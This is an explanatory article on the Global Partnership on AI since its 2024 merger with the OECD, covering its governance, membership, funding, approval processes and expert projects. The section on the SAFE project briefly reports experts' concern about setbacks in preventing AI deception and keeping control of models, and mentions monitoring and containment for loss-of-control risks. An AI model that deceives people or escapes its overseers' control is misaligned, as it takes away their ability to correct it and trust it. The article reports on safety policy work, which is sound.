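# The work programme and projects of the Global Partnership on AI since it joined the OECD in 2024

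## How the partnership was formed and who decides its programme

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental initiative on the responsible development and use of AI. Its members, 46 countries and the European Union, agree on a programme of policy research, databases and events, with advice from a pool of several hundred specialists. GPAI took its present form in July 2024, when the original GPAI merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

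### Two AI programmes at the OECD

France and Canada announced the original GPAI in 2019, and fourteen countries and the European Union founded it on 15 June 2020. Its purpose, according to the OECD's (2024) merger announcement, was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy". Outside experts did much of the work. The OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, lists four expert working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported them. Japan later set up a third centre at its National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), according to NICT's *Tokyo Centre of the GPAI Expert Community*.

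Meanwhile, the OECD had its own AI programme. In May 2019 its members adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20 drew on them for its own principles a month later. According to the OECD's chronology, it set up a network of AI experts called ONE AI in 2020 and a Working Party on AI Governance, made up of government delegates, in March 2022.

The two programmes overlapped a good deal. All the countries in the original GPAI also belonged to the OECD, except Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Both expert networks had a group working on data. The OECD also hosted the original GPAI's secretariat, under an agreement with Canada and France.

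### Why they merged

That hosting agreement was due to end in December 2023. Members spent part of the year negotiating a new one but failed to agree. They extended the old agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and a working group, initially of eighteen members, began looking for a permanent model. This account comes from the concept note setting out the merger (GPAI, 2024), which gives no reason why the talks failed.

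On 7 March 2024 the working group put two options to the Executive Council, one of the original GPAI's governing bodies. The first would keep the existing governance but move the secretariat out of the OECD. The second would create a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the second at the same meeting and asked for a detailed proposal that would preserve GPAI's identity and brand.

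The concept note argues for integration mostly on practical grounds. A single secretariat would avoid duplication and cost the original GPAI's members less. Existing OECD rules would govern the money, so nobody would have to negotiate another funding agreement. That must have appealed to governments that had just spent months trying and failing to conclude one. GPAI gave up some independence, and the merged body operates under the OECD's rules of procedure. The New Delhi Declaration by GPAI (2024), which announces the merger, also recalls the ministers' 2023 pledge to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity".

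Time was also short because the hosting arrangement was due to run out on 30 June 2024. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3–4 July.

### Who sits in each body, and who decides

The concept note that ministers annexed to the New Delhi Declaration remains the fullest public description of how GPAI works. Under the note, the Plenary, a meeting of all members held at least twice a year, makes the main decisions. It develops and endorses the programme of work and its budget, admits new members, and approves and declassifies GPAI's output (declassifying is the OECD's term for formally releasing a document to the public).

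Members decide by consensus, either at meetings or by written procedure between meetings, so one government can hold up a project. Representatives of business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community attend as observers, as do the three Centres and the co-chairs of the expert working groups. Observers can speak but take no part in decisions. Other countries and international organisations may also observe if the members agree by consensus.

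A Steering Group prepares proposals between Plenaries, meeting as often as once a month. It makes no decisions, but experts and outside groups have the most influence over the programme through it. Stakeholders, expert co-chairs and one representative from each Centre sit on it with some governments, and any of them may propose a project for discussion. The Plenary chooses the group each year. For the first months, GPAI planned to combine the steering bodies of its two predecessors. That made sixteen government members, including the European Union, with India and Serbia the only countries from outside the OECD.

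The Council, made up of members' ministers, gives the programme high-level direction and endorses the Plenary's work. Under the concept note, the Council would meet once a year, and each meeting would end in a statement or declaration. The country in the chair hosts the meeting and normally pays for it. The outside groups that attend the Plenary also attend the Council, but send more senior representatives.

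The OECD's Secretariat carries out the programme under the members' direction and in consultation with the experts. Its staff draft the outlines and reports, organise the events and maintain the databases. The Secretariat has no say in the final decision, but its role is large because the governments mostly react to texts it has written.

The expert community combines the original GPAI's specialists with those of ONE AI. Members nominate experts, and the Secretariat can invite others to fill gaps in discipline, region or gender balance. Experts' terms do not expire. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* puts the number of experts at over 500. This figure is approximate because nominations are open year-round, and it does not show how many experts are active.

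The Centres are formally part of this expert community but, unlike the rest of it, they have staff and national funding. They are CEIMIA in Montreal, the French computer science institute Inria in Paris, and NICT in Tokyo. Until recently they were called Expert Support Centres. They can propose and lead practical projects, mostly under a separate brand and outside GPAI's budget.

### Equal footing and membership

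The concept note puts all GPAI members on an "equal footing", which it defines as the absence of any distinction between members in any aspect of GPAI's operation. Without this principle, the six non-OECD countries among the initial members could easily have had less say than the 38 OECD countries. The principle covers the work programme, the governing bodies and the admission of new members. It also extends to recruitment. In June 2024, arrangements were under way to let nationals of every member apply for Secretariat posts.

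The choice of chairs fits the principle. India and the Slovak Republic shared the chair for the rest of 2024, Serbia and the Slovak Republic in 2025, and Korea and Singapore in 2026. Each pair has one OECD member and one non-member, although the concept note requires this only for the transition.

The principle is weakest on funding. GPAI approves its own budget, which then becomes part of the OECD's overall budget, but countries outside the OECD take no part in adopting that overall budget. They also pay a flat annual fee instead of the contributions OECD members make.

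As of July 2026, the OECD listed 46 member countries plus the European Union. Eight of the countries are outside the OECD: the original six, plus Malta and Saudi Arabia, which joined in February 2026. Some sources are out of date. The Korean technology outlet DigitalToday (2026) still used the figure of 44, which dates from the merger, in its report on the February meeting that welcomed the two new members. The May 2026 entry in the OECD's policy database describes only the fourteen founding countries and the European Union, and leaves out the Tokyo Centre.

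A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD's AI Principles, show that it plays an active role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate competent experts. Existing members then decide by consensus whether to admit it. Ministers have repeatedly said that they want more low- and middle-income countries, but two years after the merger none had joined. Malta and Saudi Arabia are both high-income, and Senegal is still the only African member.

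### The first programme: Paris and Belgrade

The first Plenary met on 12–13 November 2024, and ministers held a Council in Belgrade on 4 December. According to the summary record by GPAI (2024), the Secretariat was still preparing the 2025 work plan and could offer ministers only a preliminary outline of the projects.

What ministers did settle was the name and the broad subject matter. In the Belgrade Declaration, GPAI (2024) confirmed "GPAI" as the official name "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". It then committed members to analysis and best practice on a long list of topics:

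- employment and labour
- data governance, protection and privacy
- intellectual property
- the identification and mitigation of risks
- environmental impacts, sustainable agriculture and biotechnology
- the divides between and within countries in infrastructure, data, inclusion and access, including for women and people with disabilities

This list is so broad that it excludes very little. It covers three of the original GPAI's four working-group subjects fairly directly and does not rank its items by priority, so the Plenary still decided which projects to pursue.

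The Belgrade record also gives a rare view of how members reach consensus. Someone suggested a reference to the *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* by UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural agency, which the New Delhi Declaration had endorsed only five months before. This time the members did not all agree, and the chair left it out. One delegation recorded its own interpretation of the word "gender". Another supported the declaration but needed more time for approvals at home, and the chair ruled that the text would count as adopted only once every delegation had finished its approvals.

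At the second Plenary, in Paris on 10–12 June 2025, members reviewed progress on the 2025 work plan, and the Secretariat reported that it was preparing a new project on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) with the Tokyo Centre, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). The OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community’s Innovation Workshop*, an account of a meeting in Tokyo that May, refers to 2025 as a transitional year for GPAI.

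### The Bratislava summit that left no declaration

The Belgrade Council ended with a plan for ministers to meet again in Bratislava at the end of 2025. Slovakia gave its European partners the details in May, in a note published as the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). Slovakia planned to hold the summit on 25–26 November, with sessions on computing power, energy, investment, safety, agriculture and jobs. The summit would include a ministerial Council, and ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" setting the direction of GPAI's work for 2026.

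The public record does not show that this Council took place. Bratislava hosted a large AI forum that week, on 24–26 November, but its main subject was education. It combined a High-Level Summit on AI with a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills, according to Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training. Slovakia's Education Ministry organised it with the OECD, as the Slovak broadcaster STVR's *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025) reported. A different ministry, for investment and informatisation, had represented Slovakia at Belgrade. The news agency TASR's *Drucker* (2025) reported that ministers and officials from nearly 40 countries attended the forum. That is close to the size of both GPAI and the OECD, so the attendance does not show whether the GPAI Council met there.

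Later documents also suggest that the summit did not take place as planned. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, which lists everything the Council has adopted, had no entry after Belgrade as of June 2026. The Montreal Centre's review of the period in *CEIMIA in Action* (Le Peuch, 2026) covers the autumn Plenary but no GPAI summit, and says the Centre launched its own report on 25 November, the day the summit was due to open. Part of the plan may have gone ahead within the forum's High-Level Summit, but GPAI most likely dropped or postponed the ministerial Council after May, for reasons it has not made public.

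The programme still went ahead, because the Plenary is responsible for adopting it. Members had already met in Paris on 12–14 November 2025 to review the year's projects and discuss a proposed 2026 work plan that included agentic AI among its projects, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). They had no ministerial guidance more recent than that from Belgrade.

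### New Delhi and the rest of 2026

Ministers next met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit and more than fourteen months after Belgrade. Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of Korea chaired the Council and issued a summary statement, which is weaker than a declaration because members do not adopt it as a common text. The statement (GPAI, 2026) cites the Belgrade Declaration as the guide for GPAI's work so far and lists the projects that ministers wanted to take forward, from tracking national AI policies to studying AI in agriculture.

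The next Plenary met in Paris from 9 to 11 June 2026, where members heard progress reports and discussed future activities, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026). NICT calls this the fifth Plenary, but only four have published dates. Descriptions of the work plans also differ. NICT referred to separate plans for 2025 and 2026 in November 2025, but to a single "2025-2026 Workplan" the following June. Le Peuch reports that members were already developing the 2027 plan at the November meeting. A two-year programme with a project list for each year would explain NICT's two descriptions.

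A second Plenary should follow before the end of 2026 if GPAI keeps to its minimum of two a year. The OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance*, on ways to establish that AI systems are safe and reliable, is scheduled for 8 December 2026 at its conference centre in Paris. Expert workshops accompanied the Plenaries of November 2025 and June 2026, so the next Plenary may well take place that same week, but there was no public confirmation as of 5 December.

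## How outputs are produced, published and paid for

Every member government must accept a core GPAI report before it is published, but governments can only comment on the applied projects run by the Centres and other experts.

### From outline to publication

In its June 2024 concept note, GPAI sets out how a report, paper or technical framework should come about:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts, in line with the programme that the Plenary has adopted.
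2. The Steering Group comments on the outline.
3. The Plenary comments on the revised outline.
4. The Secretariat writes the full document in consultation with the experts.
5. The Plenary either asks for changes or approves and declassifies the document.
6. The Secretariat publishes it on a GPAI webpage hosted by the OECD, with the logos of both organisations.

Governments therefore see a report at least twice, once as an outline and once as a full draft. They receive the papers three weeks before each meeting. The Plenary meets twice a year, so if both stages waited for a meeting, they would be about six months apart. Another round of comments could add six more months, unless members decided in writing.

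Events need much less clearance. Members, experts, the Steering Group or the Secretariat can suggest a workshop. The Secretariat then writes the agenda, informs the Steering Group and the Plenary, runs the event and sends the Plenary a summary. For a database, the Secretariat takes a proposal to both bodies, revises it and gives the Plenary another chance to comment before the site goes live. Under the concept note, a database does not need formal approval, which is sensible because the Secretariat updates it all the time.

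### Two papers that took this route

The OECD published its first paper on agentic AI fairly quickly, on 13 February 2026, about eight months after the Secretariat told members that it was preparing the project. Members had discussed the paper at the November 2025 Plenary, and more than 190 experts had attended a workshop on the subject, according to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article on the marketing trade site PPC Land. No Plenary met between November and February, so members probably gave their final approval in writing.

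Sixteen delegations commented, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, which are not OECD members, although PPC Land describes all sixteen as members. Saudi Arabia had not yet joined GPAI when the Plenary discussed the paper. It could probably comment because the OECD allows applicants to take part in meetings while members consider their application.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same month, sets out four scenarios for AI progress. Its opening pages contain thanks to nine delegations, the document code DSTI/DPC/GPAI(2025)/13/FINAL, and a warning not to report the paper as the official view of the OECD or of OECD or GPAI member countries. They contain no statement that the Plenary approved the paper and no approval date.

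The OECD prints such notes in other publications. *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) names the two committees that approved and declassified the text, for digital policy and for investment, and gives the date, 26 January 2026. *Independent External Evaluation of the OECD* (IOD PARC, 2023), a consultancy's review of the whole organisation, has a code ending in "FINAL" and a note that the OECD's governing Council agreed to declassify it. By analogy, "FINAL" on a GPAI paper suggests that members have cleared it, but the paper has no note confirming this.

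The first two groups of letters in the code stand for the OECD's science and technology directorate and its Digital Policy Committee. The year is probably when the Secretariat first circulated the document. The concept note, for example, kept the same number through two revisions. The "2025" in the agentic AI paper's code therefore does not show that the OECD finished the paper that year, although PPC Land reads it that way.

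### GPAI Associated Projects

Experts can also work outside the programme the Plenary has adopted. Under the concept note, they send a proposal to the Secretariat, which informs the members. Members then have three weeks to comment on the proposal and on its use of the associated brand. The brand has its own logo and colours, meant to show a link with GPAI without implying that the Plenary approved the work. GPAI's budget does not pay for this work.

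The three-week rule applies only to the proposal. Governments learn what the experts intend to do, but the rule gives them no chance to comment on the findings before publication. The concept note also does not specify what happens if a member objects. A comment is not formally a veto, but a publicly funded Centre would presumably be reluctant to ignore one from its own government.

The concept note used only the term "affiliated brand", and the name GPAI Associated Project came later. According to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, the Centres are supporting nine such projects in 2026, though the page describes only seven. Many of the project ideas come from an annual Innovation Workshop. The first took place in Montreal, the second in Paris in May 2024 and the third in Tokyo in May 2025. The 2024–25 *Rapport d'activités* of CEIMIA, the Montreal Centre, describes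 the workshop as the basic mechanism for drawing up the associated projects' work plan.

The Centres' method has three stages after the workshop: a "lab" for research, an "incubator" for piloting and scaling up, and an "academy" for training and sharing results. According to the OECD's account of the Tokyo workshop, governments can take part by submitting ideas, supplying real cases or testing the tools.

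An associated project can also produce a full GPAI publication. The Plenary would have to review and approve it, and it would then carry the GPAI and OECD logos like any core report.

### How to tell the outputs apart

OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy, adds to the possible confusion because it also carries signed blog posts, some of them about GPAI papers. The most useful clues are these:

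| Output | What governments did | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Core report | Approved and declassified it in the Plenary | A document code containing "GPAI"; recent papers also belong to the series OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers |
| Associated output | Had three weeks to comment on the proposal | The label "GPAI Associated Project" and the name of a Centre |
| Signed post | The concept note gives them no role | A named author and a place on the OECD.AI blog |

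Disclaimers don't reliably show whether an output is official. The OECD blog post *What agentic AI is and does* ends with a notice that the opinions are solely those of the authors. The same notice appears under the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs*, which two ministers issued after an official Council meeting. Core papers have a different disclaimer.

A report's web address does not establish its status either, since CEIMIA links to copies of its project reports on OECD.AI's servers. An AI publication with the OECD's name on it is not necessarily a GPAI one. The due diligence guidance, for instance, went through two OECD committees instead of GPAI's Plenary. Keywords on the OECD's publication pages are more helpful. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) is tagged "Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence" and "Working paper", although it too lacks an approval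 note.

### The price of consensus

The OECD describes the two brands as complementary, one for policy consensus and the other for exploratory, applied work, and CEIMIA's annual report gives much the same account. There is still a trade-off between them. A report that all 47 members have accepted is hard for any of them to disown, but any one member can delay it or press for softer wording. The Centres are freer to publish what they find, but governments can ignore their work more easily.

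It is unclear how often members use their power to block a report. No case is public, but drafts stay internal until the Plenary releases them, so this is weak evidence that blocking is rare. Agreement can be fragile, as when the chair dropped a reference to UNESCO from the ministerial declaration in Belgrade. But a ministerial declaration is more political than a working paper, and the agentic AI paper went from project to publication in eight months, which does not suggest a serious blockage.

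Most governments may not engage closely with the drafts. Seven of the nine delegations that Hobbs and colleagues thank for their comments also commented on the agentic AI paper. If the acknowledgements are complete, a fairly small group of interested governments shapes the texts and the others accept them.

Members agree to release a working paper, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent their views. A government could therefore approve the release of the scenarios for 2030 and still reject the assumptions behind them. The difference in official weight between a core paper and an associated one is smaller than the word "consensus" implies.

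Most of the published criticism concerns the arrangement that the merger replaced. In Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), Andrew Wyckoff, a former head of the OECD's science and technology directorate, writes that the Centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw all of the original GPAI's substantive work, which left other countries feeling that Canada and France were in control. The purpose of the work was also unclear. Experts expected to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries wanted them to produce practical tools and leave policymaking to governments. Wyckoff blames this for the experts' frustration and for "a dearth of useful outputs".

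Wyckoff expected the merger to solve these problems, a view that may reflect his time as an OECD director. The new system does deal with the confusion over purpose, because policy analysis now goes through governments and the Centres concentrate on applied work. Experts who had hoped to write policy recommendations independently cannot do so under the GPAI name.

IOD PARC found that members' dealings with the OECD Secretariat in the Council and its standing committees involved too many documents and meetings, and too much attention to process at the expense of substance. It finished its evaluation before the merger and concentrated on economic surveillance, employment and climate change, so it did not assess the AI programme. But GPAI follows the same rules of procedure, and its rounds of outlines, comments and drafts could easily lead to the same problems. IOD PARC also reported growing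 demand for products that members can apply to their own circumstances, which the associated projects could help to meet.

### Who pays for the core programme

The Secretariat relies mainly on the core budget of the OECD's AI programme. All OECD countries contribute to that budget and no longer pay a separate GPAI fee. Other GPAI members pay an annual fee of EUR 20 000, which is 63% less than the EUR 54 000 given in the concept note for the old arrangement. Some of these members also take part in the OECD's committee work on digital policy, and under the concept note they do not pay a second charge for it.

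If all eight member countries outside the OECD pay the standard rate, their fees total EUR 160 000 a year. Before the two newest members joined, the total would have been EUR 120 000. Both figures exclude the European Union, which takes part in the OECD under a separate protocol. The concept note does not specify whether the EU owes the fee.

Wyckoff estimated that a new international body needs at least USD 5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The eight fees would cover only a few per cent of that, so OECD countries pay nearly all of the fixed costs, while the other members have an equal say in GPAI's decisions. The fee is low enough that it is probably not the main reason no low- or middle-income country has joined since the merger.

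No public figure appears to exist for the OECD's total spending on AI, and GPAI's share would be hard to separate. The OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, which works on many subjects, led the drafting of the paper on AI trajectories. The agentic AI paper was also part of a wider OECD project called Thriving with AI, according to PPC Land.

Wyckoff considered the OECD's mix of regular dues and voluntary contributions both stable and flexible, but IOD PARC described the dues as over-stretched, the budget process as complex and the funding model as too rigid. If these criticisms also apply to the OECD's AI work, GPAI has a more secure income than before but has to compete for it with the OECD's other work. Governments can add voluntary contributions for a particular project, which gives those with money to spare some influence over which projects go ahead.

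Council meetings are outside the regular budget. Under the concept note, the chair's country should pay for them even when ministers meet in Paris, but other arrangements are allowed. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology hosted the February 2026 meeting, according to the OECD's *GPAI Council meeting co-chairs summary statement* (2026), although India was not in the chair. Adding the meeting to India's AI Impact Summit was presumably fairly cheap, but who paid is not public. Because ministers can meet only if a government provides the money, the Council is less dependable than the Plenary.

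### How the Centres raise money

Besides their national funding, the Centres can seek money or help in kind from others for individual projects.

CEIMIA's annual report has a chapter on its finances, but it contains no income or spending figures. It says only that auditors found that the accounts for the year to 31 March 2025 gave a fair picture. The chapter on partnerships is more informative. By CEIMIA's count, it has taken part in projects worth more than CAD 12.1 million since it began work, about CAD 4.0 million of it to start projects and CAD 8.1 million to expand them. The sources it names include:

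- CAD 3.6 million from the United Kingdom for projects on data justice and trust
- CAD 2.1 million over three years, also from the United Kingdom, for a database to help reach net-zero emissions
- CAD 1.5 million from Singapore for technologies that protect privacy when organisations use data
- CAD 584 000 from partnerships with centres of excellence in Canada and abroad
- CAD 475 000 from philanthropic donors
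- CAD 435 000 from Canada's International Development Research Centre for work that supports low- and middle-income countries

The two British contributions make up almost half of the total. They also weaken Wyckoff's criticism that foreign governments found it nearly impossible to fund the Centres. CEIMIA is a non-profit organisation, which may make it easier to fund than a government body.

The CAD 12.1 million is worth roughly EUR 8 million, or around EUR 2 million a year since 2021. That is more than ten times the annual fees of GPAI's eight non-OECD countries. The comparison is loose because CEIMIA counts the full value of projects it takes part in, and some of the money may never pass through its accounts.

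The British-funded database is almost certainly Weave, an open platform for data on electricity use. CEIMIA developed it with the Centre for AI and Climate and puts the British government's support at over GBP 1.2 million (about CAD 2.1 million). Weave holds more than two billion rows of smart-meter data from over two million British homes. Researchers can use it to study local electricity demand, which network operators need to understand to rely less on fossil fuels. CEIMIA reports downloads from more than 40 countries.

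Weave does not seem to be a GPAI Associated Project. CEIMIA does not call it one, and the OECD does not list it among the 2026 projects, though it names only seven of the nine and Weave could be one of the other two. Most likely, Weave is CEIMIA's own project and grew out of its earlier work on AI and climate change for the original GPAI.

The same applies to CEIMIA's study of AI interoperability, meaning how far different countries' rules and technical standards can work together. Le Peuch reports that Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported the first phase. The researchers examined four successful and failed attempts at interoperability in other sectors, and drew up roadmaps for governments, companies, standards bodies and non-profit organisations. CEIMIA launched the report and a policy guide in November 2025. Le Peuch does not call the study an associated project, nor is it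 identified as one in the OECD's list.

The label matters more for this study than for Weave because Google has a commercial interest in rules that are compatible across borders. GPAI's members would have had three weeks to comment on the proposal if the study had used the associated brand, but that rule does not cover CEIMIA's independent work. CEIMIA names its funder, but the amount is not public. It planned to diversify its income in 2025–26, so more projects of this kind are likely.

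## Expert projects that continued and new ones run by the Centres

Of the 25 projects in the original GPAI's last work plan, two clearly continued after the merger as GPAI Associated Projects. The experts finished eleven others. Seven have no published final result, and the remaining five probably never got beyond a proposal.

### What became of the 2024 work plan

GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) sets out a plan for 2024 with 13 continuing projects and 12 new ones. Five of the new projects came from a workshop in Montreal and needed a government to adopt them, because the annual project funding from Canada and France did not cover them.

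| Outcome | Projects |
|---|---|
| Continued as associated projects | Scaling Responsible AI Solutions; government as a provider of data for AI |
| Published results in 2024 or 2025, no clear successor | SAFE (safety of generative AI); public algorithms; gender inclusion; social media governance; AI and the environment; digital ecosystems for communities; co-generated data; Empower AI Workers; AI for Fair Work; generative AI and work in South America; a global dialogue on generative AI and work |
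| No final report in the archives | CAST (a design framework for AI systems); AI literacy for factory workers; generative AI and medical practitioners; AI in small firms; AI in farming; intellectual property; innovation and regulation |
| Workshop ideas with no sign of a start | Shared access to computing power; an academy; audits of developers' safety commitments; a collaboration space; AI against climate change |

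This sorting is approximate, because the OECD keeps archives for the four old working groups but has not announced which projects it closed. All seven projects in the third row came from the two groups supported by Inria, the Paris Centre. Poor record-keeping there may explain this as much as unfinished work does.

The OECD's *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation* still lists the four innovation projects as "current", but the only 2024 output it lists is a report on an online meeting about farming that India's IT ministry held that April. By then the experts had built a web portal to help small firms adopt AI and were planning an "incubator" for standard contract terms. The archive does not record what happened to either. The OECD's *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work* includes the factory workers' course and the study of medical practitioners among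 the 2024 projects, but has no reports for them. CAST is not on that list, so the experts had probably dropped it.

At least one finished project seems to have continued outside GPAI. In early 2024 the environment team planned a "Net Zero Data Space" to give researchers access to climate and energy data (Le Peuch, 2024, *2023 GPAI Summit*). Weave, CEIMIA's open platform for electricity data, serves much the same purpose.

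The European Law Institute co-sponsored another project from the start, working with GPAI's experts on who holds rights in data that several parties create together, including generative AI prompts and outputs. The institute presents the results as a "Final Approved Report and Principles" in its *GPAI Project on Co-generated Data*. That approval is presumably the institute's own, since the OECD attaches the same notice to all the archived reports, explaining that the experts planned them before the merger and that GPAI's members did not approve them.

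### Finished work and the evidence that anyone uses it

CEIMIA ran the project on gender equality, one of the best documented, with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They consulted more than 200 people from over 50 countries and published a report with 14 recommendations and a guide to carrying them out, both in English, French and Spanish. They argue that AI systems tend to reproduce existing inequalities unless designers and governments deliberately counter them. They say governments should therefore build equality into every stage of a system's life and not stop at symbolic inclusion.

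More than 100 people attended the launch in Montreal on 26 November 2024. CEIMIA counts 8,415 impressions for its LinkedIn campaign but does not name a government or company that has adopted any of the 14 recommendations.

The project on public algorithms began as a plan to create new national and local registers of the automated systems that public bodies use to make decisions. By November 2024 the experts had instead published a survey of transparency instruments, case studies of registers in Chile, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and recommendations for governments, all listed in the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*. These could help a government that already wants a register, but the archive does not mention any new register that resulted from the project.

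CEIMIA says more than 60 organisations have tested or adopted its projects' results since 2021, which is its broadest measure of use. This figure is more informative than its count of 87 outputs over the same period, but it includes work outside GPAI. CEIMIA does not list the organisations, and it counts those that ran a single trial along with those that permanently changed a policy.

AI for Fair Work has better evidence of an effect, though it dates from before the merger. The experts worked with Fairwork, a project of the Oxford Internet Institute, to rewrite the OECD AI Principles with more emphasis on pay, contracts and management. They then used the new version to assess Amazon in the United Kingdom and Sama, a firm whose workers label data in Kenya and Uganda. In December 2023 they reported that pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation at Sama had improved significantly.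 The assessors were judging the effect of their own principles, so an outside check would be useful. They published another report on Amazon's warehouses in June 2024 and ratings of firms in the AI supply chain in December 2024.

### SAFE: from Hiroshima to Dubai

SAFE (Safety and Assurance of Generative AI) was the original GPAI's main response to ChatGPT. Early in 2023 the United States asked for a quick analysis of how generative AI would add to existing problems. Inma Martinez, who chaired the expert group, arranged a town hall between experts and governments on 15 May. Later that week G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and began a process on generative AI that called on GPAI to run practical projects. The SAFE proposal came out of the town hall, and GPAI added it to the work plan at its New Delhi summit in December 2023.

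The plan had three steps, according to NICT's *SAFE Project*. The experts would map the organisations working on AI safety, assess whether their solutions were effective and feasible, and then present solutions to governments. NICT's new Tokyo Centre took on the project as its core mission when it opened in July 2024. Martinez and Cyrus Hodes, another GPAI expert, became co-leads and set up three tracks:

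- the technical safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots
- the governance of the data that goes into those models
- artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to match people across most intellectual work

The Tokyo Centre sent a call for participants to about 400 OECD and GPAI experts and chose 18. At their first joint meeting, in October 2024, some of them worried that AI safety was moving faster than policymakers' knowledge of it (NICT, 2024). They also wanted closer contact with the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The tracks held seven meetings in total. The project ended at the end of 2024, which left it three months, very little time for a three-step plan of this size.

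That probably explains why the main report is a survey. Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models*, cover the first two tracks and review how developers, safety institutes and research laboratories check their models. They group the methods under five headings:

- interpreting the internal processes by which a model reaches an output
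- auditing the data pipelines, training procedures and operating environment
- measuring whether outputs are accurate, fluent and relevant
- diagnosing failures systematically
- attacking the model to find out whether it resists manipulation

In their view, this testing is still "a best-efforts approach with limitations". They want common standards, and certification where mistakes could be serious, as in healthcare, finance, aerospace and self-driving vehicles.

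On data governance, Cortés and colleagues argue that technical testing is not enough if nobody can establish where a model's data came from or whether it is accurate. They recommend audits that go beyond data protection law and cover the training data and the data a system handles in use. They also found that engineers, regulators and policymakers use words such as "safety", "alignment" and "explainability" in different senses. This hinders common standards because two countries could agree on a safety test but mean different things by "safety".

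Most of this is sensible but general. The experts reviewed other people's testing and did none of their own, so the report is more useful as an introduction for officials than as new evidence about models. The report is dated June 2025, but the OECD published it on 2 September, eight months after the project ended. The experts, by then more worried, added an addendum that month with ideas for further research. Their foreword describes setbacks in controlling models and preventing deception, and mentions forecasts of a "point of no return" around 2027–2028 if training methods do not change.

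The AGI track had its own report, GPAI's *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (2025), and a searchable database that links risks to ways of reducing them. The database grew into GRASP (Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness) at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai. According to IT Edge News, Hodes is a fellow at the school and leads GRASP.

GRASP covers eight kinds of risk, from discrimination, misinformation and criminal use to loss of control and the race to build advanced AI. It lists tools and methods for each. Those for loss of control include monitoring systems that detect unusual behaviour and containment methods that isolate a system showing it. The French safety organisation CeSIA supervises the technical side, and the safety institute Beijing AISI contributed to the literature review, according to the OECD's *AI safety solutions mapping*.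 The project now extends beyond GPAI's membership, which includes neither China nor the United Arab Emirates.

The school has offered the mapping to GPAI and the Tokyo Centre, and one goal is to add it to the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The Tokyo Centre links to the database, but there is no public confirmation that the OECD has added it to the catalogue. GRASP completes the mapping in the original plan, but it is much less clear whether the experts ever assessed which of the listed solutions work.

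SAFE's official status is also confusing. NICT's *Publication of the SAFE Project Report* (2025) describes it as "a direct OECD project under the OECD's Workplan 2024". Yet both reports open with a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not approve them, and the 2024 work plan belonged to the original GPAI. NICT had earlier written that the reports were going through the necessary approvals at the OECD and GPAI. It may have meant clearance to publish them on the OECD's website, because according to the main report's acknowledgements, the SAFE project itself agreed to declassify that report. The notice is a more reliable guide to SAFE's status than NICT's description. SAFE is the work of 18 experts, and its recommendations do not commit any government.

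### How the Centres choose new projects

Since the merger, new applied projects have started at the Innovation Workshop, where experts and officials spend two days designing projects together. Promising ideas can then move to the Centres' lab, incubator and academy. The academy was one of the five Montreal ideas in the 2024 plan, and its designers wanted to begin with five-minute videos about AI for the general public.

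The Montreal workshop in September 2023 established the format for later ones. Participants first explored a problem broadly and chose its most important part, then did the same with possible solutions. They proposed 44 initiatives. The organisers cancelled a session on climate change because too few people signed up. In Paris in May 2024, about 120 participants produced ten project ideas in 12 hours.

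The third workshop took place in Tokyo on 28–29 May 2025. The OECD put attendance at over 170, while CEIMIA counted 140 people from 36 countries, of which 22 were GPAI members. By CEIMIA's count, only about half of GPAI's members took part in an exercise meant to match projects to governments' needs. NICT's *Tokyo Innovation Workshop* lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Fujitsu among the sponsors.

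The participants formed 12 groups under four themes, which the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* describes:

- AI in the Global South, where the groups discussed training, infrastructure and regional cooperation
- open-source AI, with proposals for shared repositories and responsible licences
- interoperability between countries' AI rules, including cross-border "sandboxes" in which regulators supervise trials of new products
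- multilingual and multicultural AI, where the main concern was how poorly large models represent less widely used languages

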